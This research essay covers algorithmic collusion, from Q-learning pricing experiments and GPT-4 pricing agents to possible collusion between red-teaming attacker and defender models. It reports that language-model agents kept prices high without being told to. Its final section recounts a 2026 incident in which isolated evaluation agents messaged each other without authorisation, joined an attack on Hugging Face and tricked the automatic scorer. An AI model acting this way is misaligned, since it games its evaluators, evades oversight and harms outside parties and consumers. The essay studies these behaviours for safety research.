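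Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s. The situation consists of the two prices from the previous period, so each program remembers only one period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After charging a, earning profit π and arriving in situation s′, the program updates one entry:

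Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the prices a′ available next. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random, and these random trials become rarer over time. It starts with no knowledge of demand and cannot communicate with its rival except through prices.

Learning was slow. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which usually took between 400,000 and several million periods. They then measured the profit gain:

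Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. An average profit of 32 in the market above would give a Δ of 0.85. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

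### Forcing one program to cut its price

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in a trained pair to cut its price for a single period, then let it return to its learned strategy. The other program kept following its own learned strategy. It cut its price in response, and both prices usually returned to their earlier levels within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, typically reducing the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4%.

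When both programs had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the cut, so it was not just copying the cut. After a small cut, both programs charged less than the forced price before raising their prices again. Prices would not have fallen further first if they had simply been drifting back to a resting point.

The programs never learned a grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that random trials would eventually have set off a price war that only more random trials could end. The strategies the programs did learn return to cooperation after a price cut. One period of memory was enough, probably because the latest prices show how far the punishment has gone.

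Two further experiments made collusion irrational or impossible. When δ was 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to about 12 points of that could have arisen because the allowed prices did not include the exact competitive price. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains. Most of the extra profit therefore depended on both patience and the ability to respond to the rival's past prices.

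### Punishment or poor learning?

High prices can also come from a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs held back output, which raises prices, and held back even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Such programs cannot sustain high prices by punishment, so they had probably failed to learn that producing more would be profitable.

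Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, traced this kind of failure to how programs update their estimates. An asynchronous learner updates only its estimate for the action it took, while a synchronous learner also updates its estimates for the other actions by working out what they would have earned. When the programs gave no weight to future profits, synchronous learning produced competitive prices, but asynchronous learning could bring prices close to the monopoly level.

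The two-price game shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm with no memory and no concern for the future estimates that the high price earns 10 and the low price earns 6, because it last tried the low price during a price war. The rival has since returned to the high price, so a cut would now earn 15. A synchronous learner would calculate this and cut its price. An asynchronous learner with a learning rate of 0.15 would have to try the low price four times before its estimate for that price rose above 10. If its random trials ended before then, it would keep the high price indefinitely without any threat from its rival.

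Giving learners knowledge about the market can correct the mistake. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), reports that building simple economic reasoning into asynchronous learners changed their prices significantly. Such reasoning could be that a lower price sells more units.

Calvano's programs also updated asynchronously, changing a single entry at a time. But the same kind of updating produced only small profit gains when the programs were short-sighted, so it cannot explain most of the result. Profit gains also tended to be largest when the programs explored extensively, which is the opposite of what we would expect if poor exploration caused them. Across settings, harsher punishments were associated with higher profit gains (correlation 0.76).

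However, imperfect learning did have some effect on prices in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. In the setting they studied most closely, both programs had found a best response to each other in only about half of the sessions, although the average loss from this was just 0.2%. The profit gain also rose slightly as δ fell from 0.35 towards 0, when it should have kept falling. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a lower δ makes new information replace old faster, which interferes with learning.

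Both mechanisms raise firms' profits and defeat the purpose of competition, but Calvano and colleagues call only the first one collusion, because economists reserve the word for high prices sustained by reward and punishment. The difference matters for prevention. More exploration, or estimates for untried actions, should undo high prices that result from a mistake, but may do nothing about prices sustained by punishment, because a firm that checks finds that a price cut would be unprofitable.

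### Language models that set high prices without training

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the same market. Two agents, each based on GPT-4, set prices for 300 periods. In every period, the researchers gave each agent its costs, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit, but did not tell them to collude or that their rival was a program.

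These models were not trained together, and their weights stayed fixed. They could adapt only by using the history and notes in their prompts. The results are therefore evidence about how existing models behave in a repeated game, unlike Calvano's, which are evidence about what co-training can produce from scratch.

Fish and colleagues compared two instructions that differed by a few lines. The first repeated the goal of profit and told the agent that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They tested each instruction in 21 runs, giving both agents the same one. Prices were above the competitive level with either instruction, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the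 monopoly level.

The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for the runs with exact published figures. The last column is Calvano's measure, calculated from the average profits.

| | Price | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4, second instruction | 1.69 | 28.6 | 55% |
| GPT-4, second instruction with a preference for early profit | 1.69 | 28.3 | 52% |
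| GPT-5.2, first instruction | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43% |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

GPT-5.2, released two years after the first runs, still charged well above the competitive price. Its average profit was lower than expected at that price because some poor runs pulled the average down. The median profit of 29.2 corresponds to a gain of 60%.

The instruction to prefer early profit was meant to test patience, but it hardly changed prices. This does not contradict the patience condition, because the instruction said only that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which is also true at a δ of 0.95. The agents' plans also mentioned price wars more often than under the original second instruction, so drawing attention to the future may itself have had an effect.

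The two instructions worked by changing emphasis. Agents given the first one still agreed, when asked, that undercutting a rival usually sells more. When an agent with the first instruction competed against one with the second, both charged above the competitive level, but the agent with the second instruction charged less and earned more. Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly and when products differed in quality.

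Wording had a similar effect in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth v to each of them, and the winner paid its own bid. In a single auction, both bid v in equilibrium and make no profit. Agents earned an average of 0.115v per auction when reminded that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.006v when reminded that higher bids win more often. Two bidders who both bid almost nothing would each average about 0.5v, so even the agents with the higher earnings were far from perfect collusion.

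*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that, in another market game, language-model agents choosing quantities of several goods divided the market by specialising in different goods. This is another way to avoid competition, and a test for matching prices alone would not detect it.

### Do the language models punish price cuts?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the agents' written plans and found that agents with the first instruction wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such plans affected prices, they returned to early points in finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. On average, this raised the next price by 0.039, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

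These experiments show that the written plans influence prices, but each effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war. Concern about price wars is therefore probably one of several causes, as Fish and colleagues conclude.

Fish and colleagues also estimated how agents responded to each other's prices. With the first instruction, if the rival's price was 0.10 lower in one period, the agent's next price was about 0.01 lower on average, and the effect faded over several periods. With the second, the response was about a fifth as large. They interpret this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

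A punishment of this size would be too weak to sustain monopoly prices. By the demand formula, a firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.82 for one period would gain about 4.3 in profit, and it would then lose only about 1 in total from the average response under the first instruction. Agents may respond more sharply to a large, deliberate cut than to the ordinary movements in this data, so a forced cut like Calvano's would be a better test. Based on this evidence, the models may keep prices high because they predict retaliation, whether or not their rival would actually retaliate.

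Asking an agent what it intends is no substitute for such a test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not.

### What joint training could change

GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods, whereas the Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands to settle. A pair of language models could therefore start co-training with a tendency to collude, which Q-learning programs have to learn.

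Training could strengthen or weaken this tendency, depending on which profits counted towards each update. If the reward for a price were only that period's profit, undercutting would earn the most and training should push prices down. If the reward were the profit from the whole run, the updates would also reflect profit lost to retaliation, and training could strengthen both the high prices and the retaliation that sustains them.

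An informative experiment would train two copies of a model in Calvano's market under each of these rewards and compare them with an untrained pair. It could then force one copy to cut its price and, separately, train a new rival against each trained copy. If the new rival profited by undercutting, poor learning would be the better explanation for any high prices. If the rival also learned to keep prices high, the trained copy had probably learned to punish price cuts effectively.

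### Which conditions attack-and-defence training shares

Punishment can sustain collusion only if the agents gain jointly from colluding, have later rounds in which to punish, remember what happened, and can recognise a partner they will meet again. A one-shot zero-sum game meets none of these conditions, and repeating it adds later rounds but no joint gain.

**Joint gain** is possible in any attack-and-defence design that fails the reward-sum test. If each agent's best response already favours the shared pattern, no other condition is necessary. For example, an attacker that prefers token attacks because of a validity bonus will keep making them without any threat of punishment. Repetition, memory and recognition matter when an agent could earn more in the short run by breaking the pattern, as a firm can by cutting its price.

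**Repetition** is less common in training than it seems. A training run contains thousands of exchanges, but methods such as Self-RedTeam reward each one separately. The update after one exchange does not depend on how the opponent will respond in the next, so across exchanges the agents learn as if δ were 0. Within a long conversation, however, an agent rewarded for the whole conversation can benefit from giving something up in an early turn. If the conversation always ends after a known number of turns, rational players would have no reason to cooperate. GPT-4 kept its prices high over a fixed run of 300 periods, but it was not told when the run would end, so how models behave with a known end needs to be tested separately.

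**Memory** usually lasts for one exchange. Self-RedTeam's defender receives only the current request, so it cannot tell whether its opponent attacked weakly in the previous exchange. Training changes the weights, but they don't record each opponent's last move. A long conversation provides that record, as do notes that an agent can keep between tasks.

**A recognisable partner** is easy to find when the same two models always train together. Training against a varied pool makes punishment harder, but a small pool may not be enough to prevent collusion. In the two-price game with δ = 0.95, suppose a firm meets one of n rivals at random in each period, and each rival remembers and permanently punishes a price cut made against it. The cut gains 5 at once and loses 4 at every later meeting with that rival. The expected discounted loss is 76/n, which exceeds the gain with up to 15 rivals. If the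 rivals cannot tell their opponents apart, the threat is weaker, because a firm that cuts its price can move on to a rival that does not know about the cut.

Poor learning does not require any of the last three conditions. Language models resemble asynchronous learners because both learn only from what they have tried. Two models could therefore stay in a profitable pattern simply because neither has found a better reply.

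Researchers could adapt Calvano's forced price cut to test whether a defender punishes an attacker. In a long conversation between a trained attacker and defender, they could replace one of the attacker's turns with a much stronger attack, then let both continue as they had learned. If the defender then acted to reduce the attacker's reward and later returned to the earlier pattern, that would be evidence of punishment. If it responded only to the content of the new attack, it would probably be defending itself.

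### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Language-model agents can also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on ways to trick the evaluation's automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR, which evaluates AI systems, did not investigate how this behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of the main model's training. A researcher told METR that the agents had been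 trained to collaborate in certain cases. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, in which agents can delegate work and communicate. This explanation concerns training agents to cooperate, so the incident is not evidence about what happens when models train against each other.
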